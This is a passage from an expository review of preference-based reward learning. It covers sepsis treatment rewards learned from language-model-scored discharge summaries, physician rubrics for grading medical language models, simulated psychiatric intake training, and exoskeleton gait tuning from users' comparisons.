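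Scoring cases one at a time takes much less work than comparing pairs. The 25,370 scores can form about 320 million pairs, apart from those with equal scores, and a program can draw as many as needed. Even 150 scored summaries would yield up to 11,175 pairs. But all the pairs depend on the same scale, so a mistake in one score affects every comparison with that patient.

### From two scores to a reward

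Suppose Patient A has the higher score and Patient B the lower one. Δ is the difference between their scores, η_A and η_B are the relevances of their summaries, and R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of their trajectories under the current reward function. The error for the pair is

w · ln(1 + exp(m − (R(A) − R(B)))),

where

w = Δ · η_A · η_B and m = m₀ + k · Δ.

With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry error from the first section. The weight w makes a pair count for more when the scores are far apart and both summaries are relevant. The margin m sets how far A's total should exceed B's, and it grows with the difference in scores. The program minimises the average error over many pairs, plus a small penalty on the square of each individual reward, which keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

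If A has a score of 5 and a relevance of 0.9, and B has a score of 3 and a relevance of 0.8, then Δ is 2 and w is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. With m₀ = 0 and k = 0.5, chosen for illustration, m is 1. If A's total is ahead by 1 point, the error is 1.44 × ln 2, or about 1.00. If A is ahead by 3 points, the error falls to 0.18, and if A is behind by 1 point, it rises to 3.06. The program therefore adjusts the reward function until A is well ahead.

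A third patient has a score of 4 and a relevance of only 0.4. When this patient is compared with A, the weight is 0.36 and the margin is 0.5, so with A ahead by 1 point the error is 0.17. This pair has about a sixth of the influence of the first pair.

The formula treats all steps on the scale as equal, so moving from a long, fatal illness (2) to survival in hospice care (3) counts as much as moving from partial recovery (4) to good recovery (5). The scale also ranks a slow death above a rapid one, although the difference may reflect how ill the patient was on arrival rather than the treatment. CN-PR avoids choosing a number for a patient's death, but the five-point scale requires similar choices.

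The program then used the reward function to train a policy on the same records with conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic algorithm that Shin and colleagues also tried. The policy needs only measurements, not notes, so a hospital could run it during treatment.

### How closely clinicians agreed with the scores

Three clinicians from the research team, based at National University Hospital in Singapore, independently scored 150 of the summaries. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.917 between pairs of clinicians and 0.910 between the language model and a clinician, so the model agreed with the clinicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

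Despite these high values, two clinicians gave exactly the same score only 74% of the time, and the model matched a clinician 72% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were by a single point. Some of the agreement is also easy to reach, because any reader of a summary can tell whether the patient died, and this alone separates scores 1 and 2 from the other three. Most patients scored 4 or 5, so many pairs would depend on a one-point difference, where clinicians disagree most. Tan and colleagues set a minimum score difference when they draw pairs, and the weighting gives less influence to pairs with small differences.

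Agreement on relevance was weaker, with a kappa of 0.68 among clinicians and 0.66 between the model and a clinician.

Still, doctors who differ widely on doses for the same patient, as the previous section described, can evidently agree fairly well on how a whole stay went. If reading a summary takes 5 minutes, the three clinicians spent about 38 hours on the check, and one doctor would need about 2,100 hours to score every summary in the study. The language model did that scoring instead. The clinicians did not compare pairs of patients, though, so the study does not show whether their choices would match those based on the scores.

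### What the learned reward measures

Tan and colleagues tested whether patients with a high total reward also did well on other measures. One was organ-support-free days, the number of days in the first week that a patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. Another was a discharge score from 0 (death or hospice care) to 7 (going home without further help).

They compared CN-PR with three hand-built rewards. The first uses only survival. The second combines survival with SOFA and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The third uses survival and NEWS2, a warning score based on vital signs. They also repeated the check on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. The table shows rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

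| Reward | Support-free days, Boston | Death, Boston | Discharge score, Boston | Support-free days, Amsterdam | Death, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 | 0.74 | −0.69 |
| CN-PR without relevance | 0.44 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.72 | −0.68 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 | 0.68 | −0.76 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.72 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
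| CN-PR with shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

CN-PR correlated more strongly with recovery than the hand-built rewards did, but somewhat less strongly with death than two of them. Weighting by relevance helped only a little. For the last row, Tan and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among patients before fitting the reward. The correlations disappeared, so they come from the scores and not from the fitting procedure.

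Some of the correlation with recovery is built in. The language model's instructions covered dialysis and where the patient went after discharge, so its scores contained much of the discharge score. The reward function also receives the vasopressor dose and whether the patient is on a ventilator. If it penalised both, it would tend to give higher totals to patients who had more days without vasopressors or ventilation.

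The correlations with death are close to the strongest possible, even though they look modest. When 15% of patients die, a reward that gave every patient who died a lower total than every survivor would have a correlation of only about −0.62, or slightly stronger if some patients had equal totals. A value of −0.57 means that a patient who died had a lower total than a survivor about 96 times in 100. In Amsterdam the figure is about 98. For the SOFA score, it was only 64 or 65 in Pei and colleagues' patients.

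This is surprisingly accurate for a function that receives neither the outcome nor any data from more than 48 hours after diagnosis. Half of the Boston patients who died had spent more than 97 hours in intensive care. Other researchers should check whether information about the outcome reaches the reward indirectly, for instance through the length of the record, since these totals are sums over all the record's blocks.

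The Amsterdam data also lacked several of the measurements, so Tan and colleagues trained a second reward function on the Boston patients without those measurements and applied it unchanged to the Amsterdam data. This tests whether the reward works in another hospital, but not whether the scoring of notes does, because they scored no Dutch summaries.

### Notes written with the outcome known

One weakness of discharge summaries as a source of preferences is that the doctor who writes one already knows how the stay ended. Suppose two patients have the same measurements and both start norepinephrine early. One recovers and goes home. The other recovers from the shock but dies of a blood clot in the lungs on the ninth day. Their scores might be 5 and 1, and the program would lower the reward for the second patient's first days, even though the doctors treated both patients the same way during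 those days.

With 25,000 patients, bad luck of this kind should largely average out, because it also affects patients who received other treatments. Averaging does not remove another error, which arises because the reward function depends on the dose as well as the patient's condition. The function can score vasopressors as harmful when they are only a sign of severe illness. Ji and colleagues described this problem in evaluations of the AI Clinician.

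One of Tan and colleagues' results would fit this explanation. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the learned reward consistently penalised higher doses of fluid and vasopressor. They consider this clinically plausible, and the penalty may well be right, since less ill patients seldom need large doses. But the same pattern would appear if the reward only reflected which patients were sicker than they looked.

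A single score also cannot show which dose helped. The score covers the whole stay, while the trajectory covers at most 72 hours, and the formula requires only that one patient's total exceed the other's. The program can therefore attribute the difference to any of the 18 blocks, or to age and chronic illness, which treatment cannot change but which are among the 48 variables. Comparing many patients narrows the possibilities only if similar patients received different doses.

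Some of these problems would remain if doctors compared the trajectories themselves, because a doctor who sees two complete courses also knows how they ended. However, a doctor could decide that a clot on the ninth day had nothing to do with the norepinephrine given on the first. The language model had partly similar instructions. It had to consider how treatment went and whether organ failure was reversible, and to assign low relevance when the outcome had no clear link to the treatment of sepsis. But it also had to score how the stay ended, and a death cannot score above 2, however good the care was.

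Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may inherit biases from the language model or from the way doctors write notes. They also warn that requiring a summary may have selected patients with unusually complete records. In future work, they propose using notes from throughout the stay to learn a reward that changes over time. This could also reduce the effect of hindsight, because a doctor writing during the stay doesn't yet know what will happen later.

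### Whether patients did better when doctors agreed with the policy

Nobody has treated a patient with the CN-PR policy, so Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' doses were from its recommendations, averaged over each patient's stay. They then examined whether patients did worse as this distance grew, adjusting for age, chronic illness, SOFA, lactate, ventilation and a measure of shock at the start.

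The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance increases by one standard deviation, a typical difference between patients. The policies differ only in the reward they maximise, except for the last, which picks doses at random.

| Outcome, Boston | CN-PR | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.31 | −0.01 |
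| Support-free days | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock ended | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +6.5 | −4.2 |
| Fluid given per block, ml | +61 | +18 | +17 | +32 | +15 |

An increase of 0.48 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 1.6. The CN-PR policy did about as well on this outcome as the policies trained on survival. It had the strongest association with the other three outcomes and with vasopressor doses. Tan and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps the same link with survival while following recovery more closely and using less treatment.

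This type of evaluation has been criticized in sepsis research. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) plotted deaths against the difference between given and recommended doses. Deaths were lowest where the difference was zero, and the paper presented this as evidence that the policy was valid. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) drew the same plot for a policy that never treats anyone. For that policy, the difference is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive more, so deaths are again lowest at zero. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) repeats the warning that such curves can appear even for a random policy.

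Tan and colleagues adjust for initial severity, which makes their analysis better than an unadjusted plot, but the adjustment cannot account for patients who got worse later. Their policy also recommends little treatment for less severely ill patients, so distance from the policy will often reflect how much treatment a patient received. This could explain why the association with fluid was so strong. They include a random policy as a check, but not a policy that never treats, which would have been more useful.

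Even the results for the random policy give reason for doubt. Shock ended 4.2 hours earlier for each standard deviation by which doctors departed from its advice. In Amsterdam, greater departure was associated with more deaths. Both associations were statistically significant, although Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent.

Random advice contains no information about the patient, so these associations must come from how doctors choose doses. With five levels of each drug, a patient who receives neither drug is on average 3.2 levels away from random advice, while one who receives the middle level of both is 1.9 away. The distance therefore partly reflects whether a patient was treated, and the adjustment did not fully remove this effect.

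Tan and colleagues state that their results are associations and do not show that the policy is the best one or that following it would help. They did not use the standard methods for estimating a policy's value from records because those methods need a common reward, and each of their policies had a different one. They call for tests before any clinical use, both in simulation and in shadow mode, as in the AI Clinician's XP1 study.

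### When patients and clinicians want different things

Discharge summaries also contain only the staff's account, and patients may see things differently even when nobody has made a mistake. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite an experiment in which patients and healthcare providers weighed six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they had to take the drug and how often. Providers ranked those last two features lowest of the six.

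Pooling both groups' answers would hide this difference, as it can with doctors who disagree, so PiPrO keeps the two apart. For each case, it starts with one text written from the community's point of view and one from the physician's, and a language model turns each into a list of numbers. A small neural network converts each list into a score. The program then combines the scores as

alpha × community score + (1 − alpha) × physician score

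and converts the result into a probability, for example that a patient will take a medicine as prescribed.

If the community score is 2 and the physician score is −1, an alpha of 0.5 gives a total of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. An alpha of 0.2 gives a total of −0.4 and a probability of 0.40. The program recommends "yes" when the probability is above 0.5, so in this case the recommendation depends entirely on how the two scores are weighted.

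The program learns alpha by trying different values and favouring those that lead to recommendations both groups endorse. Alpha also weights those endorsements. Every case uses the same alpha, so PiPrO cannot give patients more say about side effects and physicians more say about dosage.

All the data were synthetic, and no real patient or physician provided a label. Templin and colleagues generated 10,000 scenarios, each with a known correct answer. The simulated community answered every case, but each answer had some probability of being flipped. The simulated physicians answered only a random selection of cases and were biased towards predicting that patients would take their medicine.

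The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from about 0.37 to between 0.09 and 0.10. Alpha moved towards the physicians when the community's answers became noisier, and towards the community when the physicians became more biased. It stayed near the middle when both got worse. In a test with no noise or bias, however, alpha rose almost to 1, which gave the physicians' answers very little weight. Across the conditions that Templin and colleagues examined, predictions were most accurate when alpha was between about 0.4 and 0.6, but the learned alpha often went to one extreme.

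The simulation also leaves out the conflict that motivated it, because it generates both groups' answers by distorting a single correct answer. When the groups disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. In the cholesterol drug experiment, however, both groups were right about what mattered to them. Data on reliability can help decide whom to believe about a fact, but not how much a patient's wish for fewer injections should count against a physician's priorities. Templin and colleagues say the next step is to collect real data from both groups, and they note that a yes-or-no label doesn't record how strongly someone holds a preference.

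*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) proposes asking patients directly, with a questionnaire. The method uses each patient's answers to estimate how much weight to give a treatment's effectiveness and its toxicity, then looks for the sequence of treatments with the highest weighted total. The weights can differ between patients and change as a chronic disease progresses. A few questions per patient would replace comparisons of whole treatment courses, but researchers have to decide in advance which outcomes the patient can weigh.

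## Physicians who grade medical language models

Many more physicians have helped evaluate medical language models than have taken part in the sepsis studies, because they can judge a model's answer without a patient present and a bad answer in a test harms nobody. Most wrote lists of what a good answer should and should not contain, rather than comparing pairs of answers. A second language model then checks answers against these lists.

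### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test for medical language models, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. The test consists of 5,000 conversations with laypeople or healthcare workers, and a model must write the next reply in each. Most are synthetic, and others come from people trying to provoke mistakes.

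The physicians' lists contain 48,562 criteria, or about 185 per physician. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, give a median of 11 per conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion describes one feature of the reply and carries a number of points, which is negative if the feature is undesirable. A grader decides only whether the reply meets the criterion. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) mentions necessary facts and the avoidance of technical jargon as typical subjects. The score is

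points for all criteria met / highest possible number of points.

Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a six-year-old's fever. A made-up list of criteria gives 8 points for naming the warning signs that need emergency care, 5 for a dose based on the child's weight and 3 for plain language. It subtracts 9 points for suggesting aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A plainly worded reply that names the warning signs but gives no dose scores 11/16, or 0.69. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but also suggests aspirin scores 7/16, or 0.44. Because the list ranks replies, it could serve as a reward function for training a language model.

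### Lists or comparisons

When a physician compares two replies, the judgment covers only those two, and a program has to estimate how the physician would judge others. A list of grading criteria applies to any model's reply to the same question, including replies from models built after the physician wrote the list. However, writing a list takes much longer than comparing two replies.

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba had 141 physicians build a Chinese test of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Writing took about 8 hours for an easy case, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one, and a second physician spent another 2 to 4 hours checking it. The total was roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours, or 14 to 16 per case, including the time spent writing the case.

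At the 5 minutes per comparison assumed earlier, a physician could compare 170 to 190 pairs of replies in that time. That is enough to rank just over 40 replies to one question, if the program chose the pairs well and the physician never contradicted herself. A list therefore saves time only when there are more replies than that to grade. A test that many companies use will soon have that many, and a training run may too, but a hospital choosing between two models would do better to compare their replies directly.

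Zheng and colleagues estimate that construction cost around 1.6 million yuan, a little over 200,000 dollars. That is 640 yuan per case but only 40 to 46 yuan per hour, which seems low for hospital physicians. They describe the total as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the hours are also approximate.

No known study from 2025 or 2026 trained a medical model on physicians' pairwise choices and reported the number of physicians, the number of pairs, and the hours or fees. *IIMedGPT* (2025) describes a medical model trained on 15,000 preference samples. Medical postgraduates or doctors judged the model's dialogues for safety first, then professionalism, then fluency. They cross-checked one another's work, and a medical expert settled disagreements. If each judgment took 5 minutes, judging every sample once would take 1,250 hours, and judging every sample twice would take 2,500.

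*MentalHospital* (2026) trains a model to grade psychiatric consultations, and reduces the number of judgements needed by using specialists' preferences for cases where the model has low confidence in its own grades. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely without first fitting a separate reward function.

### How often physicians agree that a reply meets a criterion

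HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This result is less reassuring if physicians often disagree.

Zheng and colleagues used their own criteria to measure agreement between two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45. Both groups graded the same replies from 11 models to 250 cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of decisions. Agreement was scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on criteria met and on criteria missed, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The average was 0.772, with a range of 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the replies. Because both groups marked about half the criteria as met, the average corresponds to agreement on roughly 77 criteria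 in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Graders disagreed a lot about whether a text contained something. Zheng and colleagues found that the disagreement often concerned replies that were broadly plausible but left important points implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who should not take a drug. The wording of the criteria can also cause disagreement. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which graders given vague criteria interpreted them differently or fell back on an overall impression.

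Automated graders did about as well as physicians. Average agreement with the two groups of physicians was 0.759 for GPT-5.1 and 0.777 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After training on more than 50,000 decisions by physicians, Qwen3-8B reached 0.826 and agreed with each group better than the groups agreed with each other. A model trained on many physicians' decisions can learn how they usually interpret a criterion without copying each physician's mistakes, so this result does not mean that Qwen3-8B understood medicine better than they did.

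GPT-5.1 was also stricter, marking 37% of criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the physicians. Strictness lowers every model's score, but it had less effect on the ranking. On the full test, four of the top five models were the same for GPT-5.1 and the trained grader.

### What a list misses

Physicians' replies score poorly on these lists. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The average answer met 10.2 of 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 language models met 40% to 52% of the criteria on the full test, even with the stricter automated grader. The models may have given better advice, but a 30-item list also favors replies more thorough than most doctors would try to write.

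Adding up points creates another problem, because a reply can make up for a missing warning by meeting several minor criteria. Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria. A reply that meets s criteria, where s is at least 10, earns (s − 9)/21, so 10 criteria earn about 5% and 20 earn 52%. But all the criteria count equally, so a reply can still earn credit without meeting the most important one.

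HealthBench's points distinguish important criteria from minor ones, but *GAPS* (2025) argues that the people who set them gave no transparent reason for ranking one item above another, and that the points have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. Preference queries were meant to spare experts from putting numbers on their priorities, but these lists of weighted criteria require such numbers again. One remedy could be to have physicians compare a sample of whole replies, then fit the points to their choices.

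A list of criteria also covers only what its author foresaw, so a reply loses no points for a dangerous error that no criterion mentions. Language models can easily write longer lists, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria made automated graders about 27% more accurate. It also cites evidence that a model inflates scores when it grades with criteria it wrote itself.

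### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. *InclusionMed* (November 2026), a comparison of medical tests, dropped it because the scores of eight models had a standard deviation of at most 4 points out of 100. It kept the successor, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks based on clinicians' own conversations with models, and it adjusts scores for reply length.

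*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports the launch results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 outside it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Physicians scored 43.7, even though they answered questions in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* (Fierce Healthcare). OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

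Results were much more favourable when physicians judged responses for safety and accuracy. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that clinicians tested 6,924 conversations before the release, and physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Part of the gap exists because the HealthBench Professional benchmark deliberately includes a large share of hard conversations. A response can also be safe and accurate but omit half of what a physician wanted to see.

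*InclusionMed* provides independent results for newer models. It graded 92,400 replies, eight per task from each of 22 models, using criteria that physicians had already written. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 in each of five areas of clinical work and GPT-6.1 Sol at least 62.1, so both must have scored above 59.0 overall. Among the ten models that ranked highest across all its tests, the median was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 48.8 for safety and ethics. Treatment planning had the lowest median of the five areas of clinical work, at 53.0.

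These models were also relatively weak at asking for missing information. The criteria for this skill had the lowest median pass rate of eight groups of criteria, at 66%. Fixed conversations can be used to test whether a model asks a good question, but testing what it does with the answer requires somebody to play the patient.

### Patients played by a language model

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model to conduct a first psychiatric interview. The model asks about the patient's history, then submits a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. The researchers started with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and used no data from real patients.

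A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the patient. It receives a profile with a diagnosis, a life history, a personality and facts to reveal only after a direct question or once the interviewer has gained some trust. At every turn, it updates the patient's mood and openness based on the interviewer's behaviour, then writes the reply. It therefore serves as a transition model, but its behaviour comes from written instructions rather than records of how patients responded.

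A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades the whole interview. Leaving out some detail, the reward is

3C − P₁ − P₂ − E.

C is a score between 0 and 1 for diagnosis, management, communication, assessment and notes. P₁ is the largest penalty for faults such as inventing facts or recommending a harmful treatment, P₂ is the largest penalty for faults such as missing a sign of danger, and E covers technical errors and interviews of 30 turns or more. A good interview with C = 0.7 and no penalties earns 2.1 points. If the model also recommends a drug that is unsafe for the patient, it loses 3 points and ends at −0.9, which is lower than the score for an interview with no merits and no faults.

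The program interviews each simulated patient several times, and training makes the replies from the higher-scoring interviews more likely. Its training data covered 48,243 psychiatric patients, along with general medical cases.

### What the psychiatrists did

Clinicians helped design the range of diagnoses and the format of the patient profiles. A language model wrote the "correct" diagnoses and treatments for the training patients, and clinicians did not review these patients individually. During training, a language model rather than clinicians graded the interviews, as with the discharge summaries in the previous section.

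The psychiatrists spent most of their time on testing. A panel of 54 reviewed 128 new patient profiles, with three psychiatrists checking each one, and approved 127 of them, some after corrections. Another 32 psychiatrists played 60 of these patients in text conversations, each once with the trained model and once with the original, without knowing which was which. Fifteen members of the panel then graded the 120 transcripts. Two other groups of experts agreed on lists of safety risks and interpersonal skills, which the researchers used to develop 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

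The table separates results that depended on psychiatrists from those that came entirely from models.

| Measure | Patient and grader | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | Psychiatrists | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of diagnoses | Psychiatrists | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | Psychiatrists | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Clinical score, from 0 to 1 | Models | 0.379 | 0.706 |
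| Missed at least one critical question | Models | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Failed to escalate an emergency, difficult patients | Models | 30.5% | 12.9% |

When psychiatrists played the patients and graded the interviews, the trained model had the higher total score in 46 of the 60 pairs of interviews. This is good evidence that what the model learned from simulated patients carried over to people. Its interviews were also much longer, with a median of 60 turns compared with 8 for the original model. With simulated patients, the trained model's median was 16. The two settings used different software, so the change from simulated patients to people may not fully explain the difference in length.

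The simulation was much less reliable as a measure. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the psychiatrists' 60 pairs of transcripts, it preferred the trained model in 55. It agreed with the psychiatrists' scores on which interview was better in 41 pairs, or 68%. Chance alone would have produced 72% agreement, because both usually favoured the trained model. In all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists' scores did not favour the trained model, the automated grader did. The grader gave a fair idea of which model was better overall but could not identify the interviews that training had made worse.

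Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the psychiatrists. Each transcript had only one grader, and the two interviews in a pair had different graders, so a strict grader could reverse the result. Schmidgall and colleagues could not measure how well the psychiatrists agreed. Having one psychiatrist compare both interviews, as in a preference query, would have removed this source of error.

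### What remains untested with patients

No patient has used the trained model in a study. Psychiatrists playing patients may describe symptoms in an orderly, textbook way, while real patients may ramble, leave after five minutes or refuse to answer 60 questions. The conversations were in English, and because they were written, the model could not detect slurred speech, agitation or poor self-care. The study did not compare the model with human clinicians or follow anyone beyond a first interview, so it cannot show whether such interviews would lead to better care.

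Schmidgall and colleagues rule out unsupervised use and propose studies in which a clinician checks the patient history taken by the model before relying on it. Omissions will be the hardest errors to catch. Software can block a dangerous prescription because it appears in the text, but if the model never asks about suicidal thoughts, the transcript may contain nothing to alert the clinician.

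## Exoskeleton users who compare ways of walking

The user of a walking exoskeleton, a motorised frame strapped to the legs and trunk, judges what the machine has just done to their own body, whereas physicians who grade a language model judge text. Each query needs only one judge because nobody else has to confirm the user's answer, but the user has to walk again for each new comparison.

Much of this research comes from the California Institute of Technology, where Maegan Tucker, Kejun Li, Yisong Yue, Joel Burdick, Aaron Ames and others worked with Atalante, an exoskeleton made by Wandercraft. It has 12 motorised joints and lets people with paralysed legs walk without crutches. Engineers compute a library of stable gaits in advance. The gaits differ in settings such as step length and duration, and a stable gait can still be uncomfortable.

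There is no formula for comfort. Designers of other exoskeletons often minimise the energy the user burns. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) measured this too, but could not tell from it what users liked, because the Atalante exoskeleton does the walking for them. They therefore used *preference-based optimisation*, a search for the best fixed settings through comparisons. The program does not learn a policy for sequences of decisions. It also needs no transition model, because the user tries every gait on the real machine.

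### How the program picks the next gait

The method, CoSpar, treats each gait as a point in a space with one dimension per setting. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model, to estimate how much the user likes each gait and how uncertain that estimate is, even for gaits the user has never tried. The model assumes that similar gaits feel similar, so an answer about one gait also changes the estimates for its neighbours.

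The user's answers so far are consistent with many possible sets of preferences. The program picks one set at random, in proportion to its probability, and the exoskeleton walks with the gait that best fits those preferences. Each gait's chance of being tried therefore roughly matches the program's estimate of how likely it is to be the user's favourite. The user then says whether this walk was better or worse than the last one, or that they have no preference, and the program updates the probabilities.

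Suppose there are only three gaits, with steps of 10, 13 and 16 centimetres. For step length, Tucker and colleagues assumed that the link between the user's liking for two gaits d centimetres apart is

exp(−d²/(2 · 3²)),

which gives a correlation of 0.61 at 3 centimetres and 0.14 at 6. Suppose also that one answer in ten is wrong. The user walks with short steps, then with medium ones, and prefers the medium. Next they try the long steps and again prefer the medium. The table shows the probability that each gait is the favourite, and therefore that the program picks it next.

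| Gait | Before any answer | After "medium beats short" | After "medium beats long" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 38% | 8% | 10% |
| Medium | 23% | 42% | 79% |
| Long | 38% | 50% | 10% |

After one answer, the program is most likely to choose the long steps, which the user has not tried. If the user prefers medium steps to short ones, they may well like long steps even more. Without the assumption that neighbouring gaits feel similar, the probability of choosing the long steps would be only about 33%, compared with 60% for the medium steps. The short steps keep a small chance throughout, in case the user made a mistake.

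Users can also suggest changes to their gait. In the CoSpar trials, they could ask for steps that were longer or shorter by 10% or 20% of the available range, and the program recorded the suggested gait as better than the one just walked. In simulations with 100 synthetic patterns of preference, suggestions always sped up the search. But suggestions are less reliable than comparisons. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) give the example of a user who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. They recommend that the model assume more noise in suggestions than in comparisons. Their paper presents *POLAR*, a software toolbox that combines the group's methods.

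### How often users confirmed the predicted favourite

Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar. Each took 20 walks, with the step length set to one of 15 values between 8 and 18 centimetres. They compared each walk only with the one before, because users have difficulty remembering more than two at once. After five walks, CoSpar had narrowed the search to a fairly small range of step lengths.

Each person then walked with the gaits that the model rated best, average and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the gaits as the model predicted, which would happen by chance about once in 216 attempts. The test was easy, however, because the gaits were far apart in the model's ranking. One of the three people also tuned two settings at a time, step length with duration and then step length with width, and the blind rankings again agreed with the model.

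CoSpar updates its estimate for every possible gait after each answer, which becomes too slow beyond three or four settings. Six settings with ten values each give a million gaits, and the user has to stand in the exoskeleton while the computer works. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this with LineCoSpar. Before each walk, the program draws a line in a random direction through the current best gait. It considers only the points on that line and the gaits the user has already tried or suggested. With ten points on the line, that is at most 68 gaits for the thirtieth walk.

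Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton tuned six settings: step length, duration, width and height, and how far the pelvis tilts sideways and forwards. Each took 30 walks and gave up to 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. They could start and stop the exoskeleton themselves and repeat a gait before answering.

The researchers then switched, without telling the users, to a test in which each user compared the predicted favourite with four random gaits. Four users preferred the favourite every time, one did so three times and one only once. The favourite therefore won 20 of the 24 comparisons, and choosing at random would produce at least 20 wins less than once in a thousand attempts. But a gait that is better than five out of six random gaits would also win 20 of 24 comparisons on average, so the result shows that the program found good gaits, not that it found the best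 ones. For the user who chose the favourite only once, the search may have failed.

| Method | Users, all able-bodied | Settings tuned | Walks before the test | Result of the blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 | 1 | 20 | All 3 rankings matched the model |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | 30 | Favourite preferred in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| ROIAL | 3 | 4 | 30 | Most labels within one category of the prediction |

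The LineCoSpar sessions lasted about two hours, one for explaining the procedure and fitting the machine and one for walking. If the walking hour included the test, each walk averaged about 100 seconds, including the answer. Counting the first hour as well, each of the 29 comparisons took about 4 minutes, close to the 5 minutes assumed earlier for a doctor comparing two patients. Each question depended on the previous answer, so a session had about 30 rounds, but the user was already in the machine and did not have to be called back.

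A doctor's answers about sepsis could help train a policy for thousands of patients, whereas an exoskeleton user's answers mainly help that user. The six users' predicted favourite gaits had step lengths from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the whole range available.

Tucker and colleagues looked for a physical measure that could replace asking users to compare ways of walking. People normally walk by falling forwards onto the next foot, while a robot designed to walk cautiously keeps its weight over the foot on the ground. The researchers fitted a formula for balance to five of the six users at a time and tested it on the user left out. It predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the preferences of each of five users, but only 12.5% of the sixth user's. A simple measure of keeping the weight over the foot on the ground predicted all of the sixth user's preferences.

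They also report that a simple measure favouring the more dynamic way of walking captured the preferences of five of the six users. Their figures don't fully support this, since the measure predicted only 50% of one of those five users' preferences and 37.5% of another's. They conclude that probably no single measure fits everyone. With so few comparisons per person, a more precise conclusion would be hard to defend.

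### Why tens of answers can be enough

These totals are far below the 225 queries that Sim-OPRL needed in the sepsis simulator, mainly because the user has far fewer options to choose from. Identifying one of 15 step lengths takes about 4 bits of information, and identifying one of a million gaits takes about 20. A session with 29 comparisons can supply at most 29 bits, plus whatever the suggestions add. The search also need not find the exact favourite, because users cannot tell very similar gaits apart. The researchers spaced the step lengths with this in mind.

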